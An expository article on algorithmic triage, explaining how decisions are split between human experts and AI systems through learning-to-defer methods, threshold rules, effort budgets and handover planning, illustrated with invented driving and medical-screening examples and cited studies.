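# Algorithmic triage: dividing decisions between a human and an AI agent

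## What it means to divide decisions between a human and an AI

In algorithmic triage, a human decides some cases and an AI system decides the others. A rule assigns each case to one of them. The cases may be separate judgements, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, or they may form a chain, as in driving, where each action changes the situation for the next. For chains, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) defines triage as a human acting in a fraction of the environment's states while an AI agent acts in the rest. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a working example, content moderation on large online platforms, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and a team of people screens the rest.

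### A car with two drivers

One example is a car that a person and a machine take turns driving. At any moment the car is in a *state* $s$, which includes its lane, its speed, and what lies ahead. Whoever is driving picks an *action* $a$, such as holding the lane, moving left, or braking. The designer assigns the action a *cost* $c(s,a)$, a number that is larger for worse outcomes (zero for clear road, small for running onto the grass, and large for hitting another car). The car then enters a new state $s'$, which depends partly on chance because other drivers are unpredictable. The probability of each possible next state is $p(s' \mid s,a)$.

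States, actions, costs and these probabilities together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of successive decisions under uncertainty. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. The designer can still include any history that matters in the state, so that a driver five hours into a shift is in a different state from one who has just started.

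A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The person drives according to a *human policy* $\pi_H(a \mid s)$, which an engineer can only estimate by watching them drive. The machine follows a *machine policy* $\pi_M(a \mid s)$, which it learns in training. Triage adds a *triage policy* $d(s)$, which assigns control in each state to either the human, $H$, or the machine, $M$. When control passes back and forth over time, this rule usually also depends on who was driving a moment ago, and it is then called a *switching policy*. A *handover* is the moment when control passes in either direction.

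Driving badly is only part of what such an arrangement costs. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, add up three charges over a trip of $L$ steps:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{L} c(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{events on the road}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{L} c_c(d_t)}_{\text{control}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{L} c_x(d_{t-1},d_t)}_{\text{handovers}}$$

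Here $d_t$ is whoever drives at step $t$.

The term $c(s_t,a_t)$ is the cost of what happens on the road. The *control cost* $c_c$ depends on who is driving, and a designer can raise it for the human if human attention is scarce. The *switching cost* $c_x$ penalises each handover, because handovers put an extra mental load on the person.

Much of the theory drops the chain altogether. Reading one X-ray leaves the next X-ray as it was, so there are no transitions to model, and in place of a state there is just a *case* $x$. Write $h(x)$ for the loss to expect if the human decides case $x$, and $m(x)$ for the loss to expect if the machine does. People have limited time, so let $b$, the *human share*, be the largest fraction of cases that the human can take. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, set the problem in essentially this form:

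$$\text{minimise}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, m(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{d(x)=M\} + h(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{d(x)=H\} \,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[d(x)=H] \le b$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise, so each case contributes the loss of whoever decides it.

Dividing decisions can produce a lower average loss than leaving them all to the person or all to the machine, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80% of stretches of road are open motorway, where the machine's expected loss is 1 and the person's is 3, and 20% are roadworks, where the machine's is 9 and the person's is 4. The machine alone averages 2.6 and the person alone 3.2, but giving only the roadworks to the person lowers the average to 1.6. Choosing the driver with the lower average would miss this gain, because it would mean automating everything. If the person can only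 manage a tenth of the stretches ($b = 0.1$), half the roadworks go back to the machine and the average is 2.1, which is still better than either driver alone.

That sum treats the stretches of road as separate cases, but the machine may deliver the car to the roadworks in the wrong lane. It also assumes that a person who takes over there drives as well as one who has been driving all along. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, warn that switching may make human policies worse in ways that records of people driving without the machine do not reveal.

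The person and the machine may also have different information. For example, a doctor may have talked to the patient, while the model has only the image. The person may therefore decide some cases better because of information that isn't in the data the triage policy uses. Mozannar and Sontag say the hard part of the problem is working out, without that extra information, when to hand a case over.

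(A warning for anyone who goes on to the papers: the letters move around. In Okati and colleagues' paper $h$ and $m$ are the predictions themselves, not the losses, while in Mozannar and Sontag's $h$ is the machine's classifier and $M$ is the human expert. A triage policy equal to 1 means "human" in Okati and colleagues' paper and "machine" in the 2021 paper on reinforcement learning.)

### Four arrangements for one decision

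Dividing decisions between a person and a machine is one of several ways to combine them. The differences between these ways are easiest to see in a single decision, such as what to do when the car is approaching a closed lane.

| Arrangement | What happens at the closed lane | Who picks the action | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | The machine merges left, as it would handle any other stretch | The machine | Nobody can overrule the machine |
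| Division (triage) | The triage policy gives this stretch to the person, who merges left; the machine drove the open road before it | Whichever party the triage policy names | Neither party can overrule the other's action; the triage policy binds both on who acts |
| Advice | The machine recommends merging left; the person follows the recommendation or ignores it | The person | The person can overrule the machine every time |
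| Narrowed options | The machine removes "hold the lane" and leaves "merge left" and "brake"; the person chooses between them | The person, from the machine's shortlist | The machine can rule an action out, and the person cannot bring it back |

Division differs from advice when the person in the car disagrees with the machine, though the two can otherwise look the same from outside. In an advice system, the person's view prevails on every stretch of road. Under division, it prevails only on the stretches assigned to the person. Mozannar and Sontag call advice the reverse of their own setting, because in advice the expert decides whether to accept the model's output, whereas in their setting a learned rule decides whether the expert gets the case at all.

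An AI can share a decision with a person by narrowing the options to a shortlist from which the person chooses. The length of the list determines how much each of them decides, ranging from a list of every action, which leaves the decision entirely to the person, to a list of one, which leaves it to the AI even though the person carries out the action.

Real systems mix these arrangements. When driving is divided between a person and a machine, a driver who can take the wheel at any time also has a veto. A person who receives a case under triage may also see what the machine would have decided, which makes that part of the work an advice system. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) allow for this possibility in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* and concede that it is hard to know in advance how people will combine the machine's prediction with their own judgement.

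### Declining a case and passing it to someone

A model can also decline a case without anyone having considered who will decide it instead. This is called abstention, selective prediction or rejection learning, and the literature on it goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between a classifier's error rate and the share of cases it declines. In the usual version, the model incurs a fixed penalty $c$ for each case it declines, so it declines whenever its expected loss $m(x)$ is greater than $c$. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for declining, the model answers only when it is at least 90% sure.

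*Learning to defer* puts a person where the constant was. The model passes the case on when $m(x) > h(x)$, when the person would do better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed the method under that name and proved that abstention is a special case of it, the one in which the person's loss is the same on every case. (If the person always loses $\alpha$, a price of $c$ for declining amounts to the person's loss plus a handling fee of $c - \alpha$.)

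Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on the non-pigmented kind. An abstaining model hands those cases to a doctor. If the doctor's error rate on them is 40% and the model's is 30% (these numbers are invented, not theirs), abstaining increases the system's errors. The model can also keep cases it should hand over. With $c = 0.1$, a model that errs on 5% of some group of cases keeps them all, even if the doctor would err on only 1%. Similarly, if the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases, however uncertain its predictions are.

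Deferral, unlike abstention, requires evidence of how people decide. Mozannar and Sontag assume only a sample of the expert's past decisions, along with the right answers. Madras and colleagues suggest that the sample need not come from the person who will take the cases, because people's errors share patterns. That is plausible for errors caused by the case itself, such as a blurred image, but less plausible for errors peculiar to one doctor.

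Researchers use the terms in this area inconsistently. Okati and colleagues list "learning under algorithmic triage", "learning under human assistance", "learning to complement humans" and "learning to defer to an expert" as names for the same approach. They use "learning to defer" for work in which no human decides the declined cases and the model receives a constant penalty for each one, and they put Madras and colleagues in that group. This looks like a mistake, because Madras and colleagues added a term for the human's loss on each case. In what follows, "learning to defer" always refers to methods that model the human.

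The model can also hand decisions to something other than a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) studies ranking and recommendation systems that fall back on another automated procedure when they decline to act. It distinguishes them from work on deferral, which usually has a human expert as the fallback and models how well that expert performs. Work on deferral has also expanded beyond a single expert. The related work in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes methods for choosing among several experts and for deferring to experts who were absent from the training data.

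### From lists of functions to streams of cases

Engineers were asking how to divide work between people and machines well before machine learning. In 1951, a report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed eleven statements about what people do better and what machines do better. Machines had the advantage in strength and routine work, and people in inductive reasoning. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should give each function to whichever party performs it better. In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in such lists but rejected the comparison. He argued that a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable, so designers should treat them as complementary. *Complementarity* now refers to a measurable result, in which a human and a machine together do better than either does alone. The 2025 paper by Straitouri and colleagues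 cites Jordan as an early source of the idea.

A list of that kind assigns whole functions once, when someone designs the system. Triage splits up a single function while the system is running. An early example comes from *Complementary computing* (Horvitz and Paek, 2007), which studied the automated switchboard at Microsoft. The switchboard used speech recognition to connect callers to one of more than twenty thousand names in the company directory. In a log of about 60,000 calls, it put 45% of callers through to the right person. Another 25% asked for a human operator, and 13% hung up. The existing rule let the software try for up to four steps, or until it had made too many mistakes, before passing the caller to an operator.

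Horvitz and Paek trained models on the log to predict, at each step of a call, how the call would end and how long that would take. Their policy estimates how much longer the caller would spend with the software and how long it would take to wait for an operator and get help. It transfers the caller as soon as it expects the operator to be faster. They tested the policy by replaying logged calls, not on live callers. Of the callers who had asked for an operator, the policy would have transferred all of them earlier if there had been no queue, and fewer as the assumed wait grew.

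The human share $b$ is not fixed here but varies with the queue, because people take more calls when they are free and fewer when they are busy. Horvitz and Paek model the operators only crudely, assuming that they always give accurate help, so at any given moment $h(x)$ is the same for every caller. In the terms of the previous section, this is close to abstention with a penalty that depends on the length of the queue.

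In 2019, Raghu and colleagues turned the idea into a general account of automation. They treated automation as choosing which cases to give to the algorithm, with full automation and human-only work as the two extremes. They argued that discussions of medical AI had instead compared the average error of an algorithm with that of doctors, as if the only options were to automate every case or none. On photographs of the retina, it was best to automate only some of the cases, even though the algorithm made fewer errors on average than the doctors. Their constraint is a budget of human effort rather than just a cap on the number of cases, so the time doctors save on the automated images can go into second and third opinions on the rest.

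The work described so far concerned cases that do not affect one another. A phone call has several steps, for example, but one caller's call does not affect the next. In 2020 Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues extended the division to Markov decision processes, where each action can affect later states. Their algorithms learned when to switch control between human and machine in simulated semi-autonomous driving, but took the machine's policy as given. The 2021 paper on reinforcement learning under triage also trained the machine for the states it would handle, again in a simulated car.

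The formulas require $h(x)$ and $m(x)$ for cases that nobody has decided yet, so someone has to predict, case by case, where the person will do better than the machine. They also do not specify who applies the rule. It could be an algorithm, the driver, or the company that built the car, and people seem to care about this separately from how much work the machine does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as the allocation of tasks together with a transfer of authority and responsibility. Participants in the study *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) likewise made separate judgements about how much an AI agent should carry out and where authority over consequential decisions should stay. The formulas also do not settle whether to divide decisions at all. A person who gets a recommendation on every case can catch any of the machine's errors,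 but has to attend to all the cases and can just as easily overrule the machine when it is right. Under division, the person has fewer cases to attend to but never sees the ones the machine gets wrong.

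## Choosing which cases the human takes

Suppose that the machine is already trained and stays fixed, and that no case affects any other. The designer then has only the triage policy $d$ to choose. Retraining the machine for its share of the cases can lower the loss further.

### The threshold rule

If the machine decides everything, the average loss is $\mathbb{E}[m(x)]$. Moving case $x$ to the human saves $m(x)-h(x)$, which is negative when the machine is the better of the two. So the average loss under any triage policy is

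$$\mathbb{E}[m(x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[(m(x)-h(x))\,\mathbb{1}\{d(x)=H\}\big]$$

The policy affects only the second term, the saving. With unlimited time, the human should take every case where the saving is positive. Under a cap of $b$ there may be too many such cases, and then the human should take the ones with the largest savings, because swapping any of them for a case with a smaller saving would raise the loss. Okati and colleagues prove that the best policy for a fixed machine is a threshold on this difference:

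$$d^*(x) = \begin{cases} H & \text{if } m(x)-h(x) > t_b \\ M & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To find $t_b$, they put a price $\tau$ on each case that the human takes (in technical terms, a Lagrange multiplier on the cap). At a price of zero, the human takes every case that they do better than the machine. Raising the price removes the cases with the smallest savings, until the human's share is down to $b$. In symbols,

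$$t_b = \underset{\tau \ge 0}{\arg\min}\;\; \tau b + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(m(x)-h(x)-\tau,\; 0)\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Pr[m(x)-h(x)>\tau]=b$, so the human takes exactly a fraction $b$ of the cases, those above the threshold $\tau$. Since $\tau$ can't be negative, some of the human's time goes unused if the human is better on fewer than a fraction $b$ of the cases. Filling that time would mean giving the human cases that the machine does better.

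Here are five cases with invented numbers.

| Case | Machine's expected loss $m$ | Human's expected loss $h$ | Saving $m-h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The average error is 0.214 for the machine alone and 0.166 for the human alone. If the human has time for one case ($b = 0.2$), the rule sends case 3, which lowers the average to 0.174. A designer who looked only at the machine's errors would send case 4, where the machine does worst, and lower the average only to 0.204, because the human finds that case hard too. Sending case 1, which the human does best, raises the average to 0.220, because the machine does it even better.

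With two slots, the rule adds case 4, and the average is 0.164, already a little better than the human's. With three, it adds case 5, and the average is 0.156, clearly better than either the human's or the machine's. A fourth slot does not help, because the human does worse than the machine on both remaining cases. Filling it with case 2 would raise the average to 0.160.

The threshold also shows the value of more human time. If the human has one slot, a second would go to case 4 and save 0.05, so an employer considering a second slot should compare its cost with that saving.

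### Experts who disagree

The human behind $h(x)$ is usually whoever happens to be on duty, and experts often give different answers to the same case. A tempting shortcut is to take their average answer and work out the loss of that. Okati and colleagues show that the shortcut understates the human's loss. Suppose a patient's disease is at grade 3, and half of the doctors would call it grade 2 and half grade 4. The average answer is exactly right. But the patient sees one doctor, who will be wrong by a whole grade. For squared error,

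$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-y)^2\big] = (\bar a - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a)$$

where $a$ is the answer of an expert picked at random, $\bar a$ is the average answer and $y$ is the truth. The shortcut drops the variance. That flatters the human most on the cases that divide experts, and a triage policy built on it will send people too many of those.

Majority votes hide disagreement in the same way. If three of five doctors get an image right, the majority is right, but a patient who sees one of the five at random gets the wrong answer 40% of the time.

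### Spending the time that automation frees

A panel that really does vote is another matter, and it costs more. Raghu and colleagues can pay for it out of their budget of human effort, which need not be spread evenly over the cases. Write $h(x,k)$ for the expected loss when people spend $k$ units of effort on case $x$, where a unit might be one doctor's opinion or a few minutes of work. The designer chooses a set $S$ of cases for the algorithm alone and divides a budget of $B$ units among the remaining cases, $T$:

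$$\text{minimise}\;\; \sum_{x \in S} m(x) + \sum_{x \in T} h(x,k_x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x\in T} k_x \le B$$

Solving this exactly would require knowing how much each extra opinion helps on each case, so Raghu and colleagues simplify and give every case in $T$ the same effort. Say there are $N$ cases and $cN$ units of effort, and the algorithm takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases. Each of the others then gets $c/(1-\alpha)$ units. The *triage score* of a case is

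$$h\!\left(x, \tfrac{c}{1-\alpha}\right) - m(x)$$

and the algorithm takes the $\alpha N$ cases with the highest scores. This is the saving from the threshold rule with its sign reversed, except that the human's loss now depends on $\alpha$: the more cases the algorithm takes, the more attention each of the others gets. Raghu and colleagues therefore try a range of values for $\alpha$ and keep the best.

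The method was tested on photographs of the retina, which doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels caused by high blood sugar. The decision was whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Several doctors graded each image separately, then a group of doctors discussed it and agreed on a grade, which was treated as correct. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's was about 4%. The best division of the images between them reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%.

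Part of that gain comes from choosing the cases well. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images and far more than its average on a small group of others, and doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on about 5%. The rest of the gain comes from the doctors' freed time. If the algorithm takes half of the images, doctors can give two opinions on each of the others without working longer in total. The 3.5% combines both effects, so a hospital that automated some of its images but didn't use the freed time for second opinions should expect a smaller gain.

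The five cases can separate the two effects. Suppose the budget is five readings. Choosing well uses three of them and gives the average of 0.156. The two spare readings are enough for a panel of three on one case. If doctors err independently, the majority of a panel of three is wrong with probability $h^3 + 3h^2(1-h)$. On case 5 that cuts the error from 0.21 to 0.114, and the overall average from 0.156 to 0.137. The panel would help less on case 3, where there is less error to remove, and less on case 4, where two doctors will quite often agree on the wrong answer. (If doctors tend to stumble over the same images, a real panel gains less than this.)

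Raghu and colleagues also allow for errors that count more when a machine makes them, perhaps because nobody is there to catch them or because patients prefer a human decision. They multiply the machine's losses by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \sum_{x \in S} m(x) + \sum_{x \in T} h(x,k_x)$$

In the five-case example, if the human has time for all five, a large enough $\lambda$ leaves every case to the human. Case 2 moves from the machine to the human once $\lambda$ passes 1.2, and case 1 follows once it passes 2.5. But $\lambda$ makes no difference on cases where the machine never errs. Raghu and colleagues could pick out a subset of the retinal images, 44% of the dataset, on which the algorithm made no errors.

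That figure comes from one sample, though, and the risk of error could still be above zero. On a second set of images, the error-free groups were smaller, and in one of three training runs the algorithm made two mistakes within the first 10% of images given to it. If $\lambda$ is large enough, two mistakes could cancel the whole benefit.

### Predicting who will err

For an image that many doctors have graded, $h(x)$ is the fraction of them who got it wrong. A new image has no grades, so Raghu and colleagues trained two small neural networks to predict the errors. For the doctors' errors, they took training images with at least two grades, split each image's grades in half, and trained one network to predict whether the halves would disagree. The other network learned to predict where the diagnostic algorithm would disagree with the doctors. Neither network learned from the true diagnosis,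 so an image that every doctor misreads in the same way would count as easy.

Triage based on these predictions still beat both the algorithm alone and the doctors alone. Triage based on the errors that the doctors and the algorithm actually made did much better still. Raghu and colleagues conclude that better predictions of who will err might help more than further small improvements in diagnosis. However, some of the gap between the two kinds of triage probably can't be closed, because sorting by actual errors also takes advantage of the doctors' random mistakes, which can't be predicted from the image.

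Okati and colleagues apply the threshold rule to training data, where they have both the truth and the human answers, and then train a classifier to predict the rule's choices on new cases. This way they don't have to estimate the two losses separately. The method works best with several human answers per case, which few public datasets have. They used 24,783 tweets, each labelled for hate speech by three to five people, and 10,000 images of galaxies, each with more than thirty labels. In both datasets they took the most common label as the truth, so $h(x)$ measures how often one person disagrees with the majority.

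Test error was lowest when people could take up to 80% of the tweets and up to 60% of the galaxies. In theory, raising the cap never increases error, because the rule doesn't have to give people as many cases as the cap allows. Error was probably higher above these caps because of mistakes in what the system learned.

The simplest method uses no information about the human and, as in abstention, hands over the cases where the machine is least sure. If the machine gives an accurate probability $p$ that an eye is diseased, its chance of error is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which is greatest at $p=0.5$. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that the best policy under a fixed review budget is to review the cases with scores closest to 0.5, but the derivation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Under that assumption, $h(x)=0$ and the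 saving is just $m(x)$. The ranking goes wrong when people and machines find the same cases hard, as with case 4. On Raghu and colleagues' images, this ranking did better than the doctors alone or the algorithm alone, but not as well as the ranking that used predictions of both the doctors' and the algorithm's errors.

Sorting by the machine's output can cause more diseased images to be missed, as a recent study of the same disease shows. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) replayed specialists' readings of 6,904 photographs through a workflow in which software clears the images it finds negative and a specialist reads the rest. VUNO, which makes the software, is among the authors' affiliations. For diabetic retinopathy, specialists had to read only 7.3% to 8.0% of the images, but the share of diseased images caught fell from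 91.7% to 88.4%.

The design makes some loss of this kind likely. An image counts as positive only if the software and the specialist both call it positive, so the workflow cannot catch a case that the specialist alone would have missed. For one of the three specialists, the published rates work out to 15 more missed cases and 21 fewer false alarms, which lowers total errors from 53 to 47. But triage still did harm if a missed case matters more than 1.4 times as much as a false alarm, which is surely true for a disease that can blind people. The workflow also didn't use the time it saved for second opinions.

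The result depends on the disease and the software. For blocked retinal veins, the same workflow cut the specialists' reading to about 12% of the images and missed no additional cases. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues evaluated several systems in England's national screening programme. They found that the systems had high sensitivity for medium-risk and high-risk retinopathy, and judged that such systems could safely triage images for human grading.

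### Where the rule breaks down

The threshold rule depends on accurate estimates. Suppose an analyst estimates the human's loss on case 3 at 0.26 instead of 0.10. The apparent saving falls to 0.04, so the single slot goes to case 4, and the average loss is 0.204 instead of 0.174.

Estimates of $h(x)$ are especially prone to such mistakes, because in normal operation people answer only the cases they receive. The correct answers to the other cases may be missing too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns the correct label only for cases it passes to a person, and only once that person has worked through the queue. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tries to fill the gaps by learning from a few of each expert's past decisions and generating artificial labels for the rest. It reports results close to those from training on all the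 true labels. But its ten experts were simulated, and each was always right on certain classes of image and always wrong on the others, a pattern that real people's errors are unlikely to follow.

The threshold rule also can't use information that only the human has. Suppose the machine errs on 12% of images of a certain kind. The doctor, who has talked to the patients, errs on 2% of those who described clear symptoms and on 30% of the others, with equal numbers in each group. The doctor's average error $h(x)$ is therefore 0.16, so the rule assigns all of these images to the machine and the error stays at 12%. Giving the doctor only the patients with clear symptoms would reduce it to 7%. The threshold rule is still the best policy that uses only the image. To do better, someone has to find out which patients have clear symptoms, which takes some of the human time that triage was meant to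 save.

Finally, both losses change over time. The machine's loss can rise when the images change. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a pilot study of retinopathy screening in Oslo, warns that small differences between training and test data seem to affect AI grading strongly. People's accuracy can shift within a day, for instance because of fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which they correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

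Mou and colleagues built triage policies that consider when a case arrives, and one version also uses the person's recent record. They tested the policies on sorting small photographs into ten categories, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The policies scored 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points higher than one that ignored time. The version that uses the recent record made similar gains when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers to it, though for one annotator the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from the pattern over time that the policy had learned in training. Feedback on recent answers mattered more when the person departed from that pattern.

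Once a policy stops sending someone cases, it gets no feedback on their performance, so it can't detect when they recover. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending these people an occasional case to check how they are doing.

### Learning how many cases to leave to people

One can also skip $h(x)$, try different divisions, and see which gives the best overall results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) did this for matching hospital patients to appointments. Each task had 20 patients and 10 half-day slots with room for two patients each, and the aim was for as many patients as possible to turn up. An algorithm made some of the matches, and a person made the rest within two minutes.

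The experiment deliberately gave the person more information than the algorithm. The algorithm used only the average attendance for each of three patient types, while the person saw each patient's actual probability of attending each slot, displayed as a grid in shades of green. The algorithm picked the matches with the highest total predicted attendance and left a set number of patients, between 5 and 20, to the person. The researchers excluded 56 people who failed attention checks, which left 800 participants, 6,400 completed tasks and about 80,000 individual matches.

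They then ran a learning algorithm called UCB1 on the recorded results. UCB1 is a standard method for *bandit* problems, in which a learner has to choose repeatedly among options whose average payoff it doesn't know. Here each option is a number of patients to leave to the person. In each round UCB1 picks the option with the highest value of

$$\text{average result so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{\text{times tried}}}$$

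where $T$ is the total number of rounds. The second term is large for options that UCB1 has rarely tried, so it keeps testing them until it has enough evidence to drop them.

Results were best when participants took 18 of the 20 patients, a human share of $b = 0.9$. Participants had better information than the algorithm about every patient, so with unlimited time they would have had no reason to leave any to it. The benefit of handing over two patients must therefore come from limits on people's time and attention, and participants did leave more patients unmatched as their share of the task grew.

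The possible divisions include leaving everything to the person and leaving everything to the algorithm, so the best division can't be worse on average than either, but it may be no better. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sorted participants by how well they did. For the top 40%, the best number of cases to leave to the person was 20, which means the algorithm added nothing. For the middle 20%, it was 15.

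The best number for the bottom 40% was 18. This odd result arose because the researchers gave random slots to any patients left over in unfinished tasks, which helped participants who had run out of time. When the researchers excluded those patients from the score, the best number for this group was 10.

The method avoids having to estimate human error case by case, but it learns only how many patients to leave to people. The algorithm's own predictions determine which ones, and they contain no information about which patients a person would match well. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that even a small task can be hard if the probabilities are close together, and they name the choice of which decisions to defer as the next problem to solve. The patients were also invented, and the researchers controlled how much less the algorithm knew than the participants, so the figure of 18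 is specific to their setup. A hospital would have to find its own number, and update it when the staff or the software changed.

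## Passing control back and forth as the environment changes

The threshold rule compares the human's loss with the machine's on each case separately. On a road, choosing a driver also requires accounting for the later consequences of that choice and the loss from any handover.

When experts are scarce, even unrelated cases affect each other, because each case sent to an expert makes the next one wait longer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* therefore includes the experts' queue in the state. A good policy may then have the AI keep a case that an expert would handle slightly better, to keep the expert free for one that they would handle much better.

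### Three stretches of road

Suppose a trip has three stretches, with light traffic, then heavy, then light again. The machine starts in control and each handover costs 1.5. The driving costs (all invented) are these:

| | Light | Heavy | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Human | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Choosing the better driver on each stretch gives machine, human, machine (M, H, M). The driving costs 5 and the two handovers add 3, for a total of 8, which is no better than letting the machine drive the whole way. The best plan is M, H, H, at 7.5, because the human costs only 1 more than the machine on the last stretch, while handing back costs 1.5.

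The best plan depends on the penalty for each handover. If the penalty is below 1, M, H, M is best. Between 1 and 2, the human should take over for the heavy traffic and then keep driving. Above 2, the machine should drive throughout. If two light stretches follow the heavy one and the penalty is 1.5, handing control back to the machine would save 2, so the machine should drive again. A good plan therefore needs a forecast of how long the light traffic will last.

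In this example the road is the same whoever drives. Now suppose that the machine tends to finish the first stretch in the wrong lane, which adds 2 to the cost of the heavy stretch for either driver. M, H, H then costs 9.5. The best plan is for the human to drive all three stretches, at a cost of 8.5, even though this adds a handover at the start and the machine would be the better choice for the easy first stretch considered alone.

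### Working backwards from the end

With three stretches and two drivers, there are only eight possible plans, few enough to check by hand. The number doubles with each added stretch, and a real plan also has to account for chance. The usual solution is *dynamic programming*, which solves the last step first and works back to the start.

Write $v_t(s,d)$ for the lowest expected cost from step $t$ to the end of the trip, if the car is in state $s$ and $d$ was driving a moment ago. For the three stretches (with the original costs) the calculation runs from the top of this table to the bottom:

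| Stretch | If the machine was driving | If the human was driving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (light) | Keep the machine: 1 | Keep the human: 2 |
| 2 (heavy) | Hand over to the human: 1.5 + 3 + 2 = 6.5 | Keep the human: 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 1 (light) | Keep the machine: 1 + 6.5 = 7.5 | Keep the human: 2 + 5 = 7 |

On the heavy stretch, for example, keeping the machine at the wheel would cost 6 now and 1 later, for a total of 7. Handing over to the human costs 1.5 for the handover, 3 for the driving, and 2 for the last stretch, which the human also drives, for a total of 6.5. Because the table records who was driving, the 2 already reflects that handing back to the machine won't be worth it.

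Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues apply the same method to the total of their three charges, for events on the road, for control and for handovers. They split each step into two layers. In the upper layer, the triage policy looks at the state $s$ and the previous driver $d$, and names a driver $d'$. This incurs the control cost $c_c(d')$ and, if the driver has changed, the switching cost $c_x(d,d')$. In the lower layer, the chosen driver takes an action $a$, which incurs the cost $c(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. The recursion is

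$$v_t(s,d) = \min_{d'} \Big[\, c_c(d') + c_x(d,d') + \sum_a \pi_{d'}(a \mid s)\Big( c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s',d') \Big) \Big]$$

with $v_{L+1}=0$, because nothing remains to pay after the last step. The triage policy chooses the driver but not the action, so the planner has to average over what that driver might do. It then averages over where each action might lead.

This setting has no cap $b$ on the human share. Instead, the control cost $c_c(H)$ plays the role that $\tau$ plays in the threshold rule, and raising it removes human control from the states where it lowers cost least. A designer who wants a particular human share would have to adjust $c_c(H)$ until the policy produces that share. A legal limit on driving hours is harder to impose this way, because a higher control cost makes human driving rarer but doesn't rule out one very long spell.

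### Learning about the drivers and the road together

The recursion needs the human policy, the machine policy and the probabilities of the environment, and a designer may know none of them. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues therefore estimate all three while the car is in use. Their algorithm, UCRL2-MC (MC stands for "multiple confidence sets"), adapts UCRL2, a standard method for acting in an unknown Markov decision process. UCRL2-MC works in trips of $L$ steps and repeats four operations.

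1. It counts what has happened so far. For each driver and state, it records how often the driver took each action. For each state and action, it records how often each next state followed. Where it has no data, it starts by treating all outcomes as equally likely.

2. It puts a *confidence set* around each estimate, meaning all the probabilities that the data have not yet made implausible. The width of a set is roughly $\sqrt{C/N}$ after $N$ observations, where $C$ grows only slowly, so four times as many observations halve the width. One family of sets covers the drivers and another covers the environment.

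3. It plans optimistically. It solves the recursion with the most favourable probabilities that the sets allow:

$$v_t(s,d) = \min_{d'} \Big[\, c_c(d') + c_x(d,d') + \min_{\pi \in \mathcal{P}_{d'}} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big( c(s,a) + \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s',d') \Big) \Big]$$

4. It uses the resulting switching policy for one whole trip, adds the observations to its counts, and starts again.

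Suppose an optimistic planner has observed a human in some state ten times. The human merged left six times and held the lane four times, and merging is better. If the set has a width of 0.4, the planner can move 0.2 of the probability from holding to merging, so it plans as if this human merges 80% of the time. The planner tends to give control to drivers it has rarely observed, much as UCB1 favors rarely tried options, until new observations correct the estimate.

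This is a sensible way to learn in a simulator. On a public road, it would mean giving control to a driver partly because nobody knows how well that driver copes there, and it might take a collision to show that the driver copes badly.

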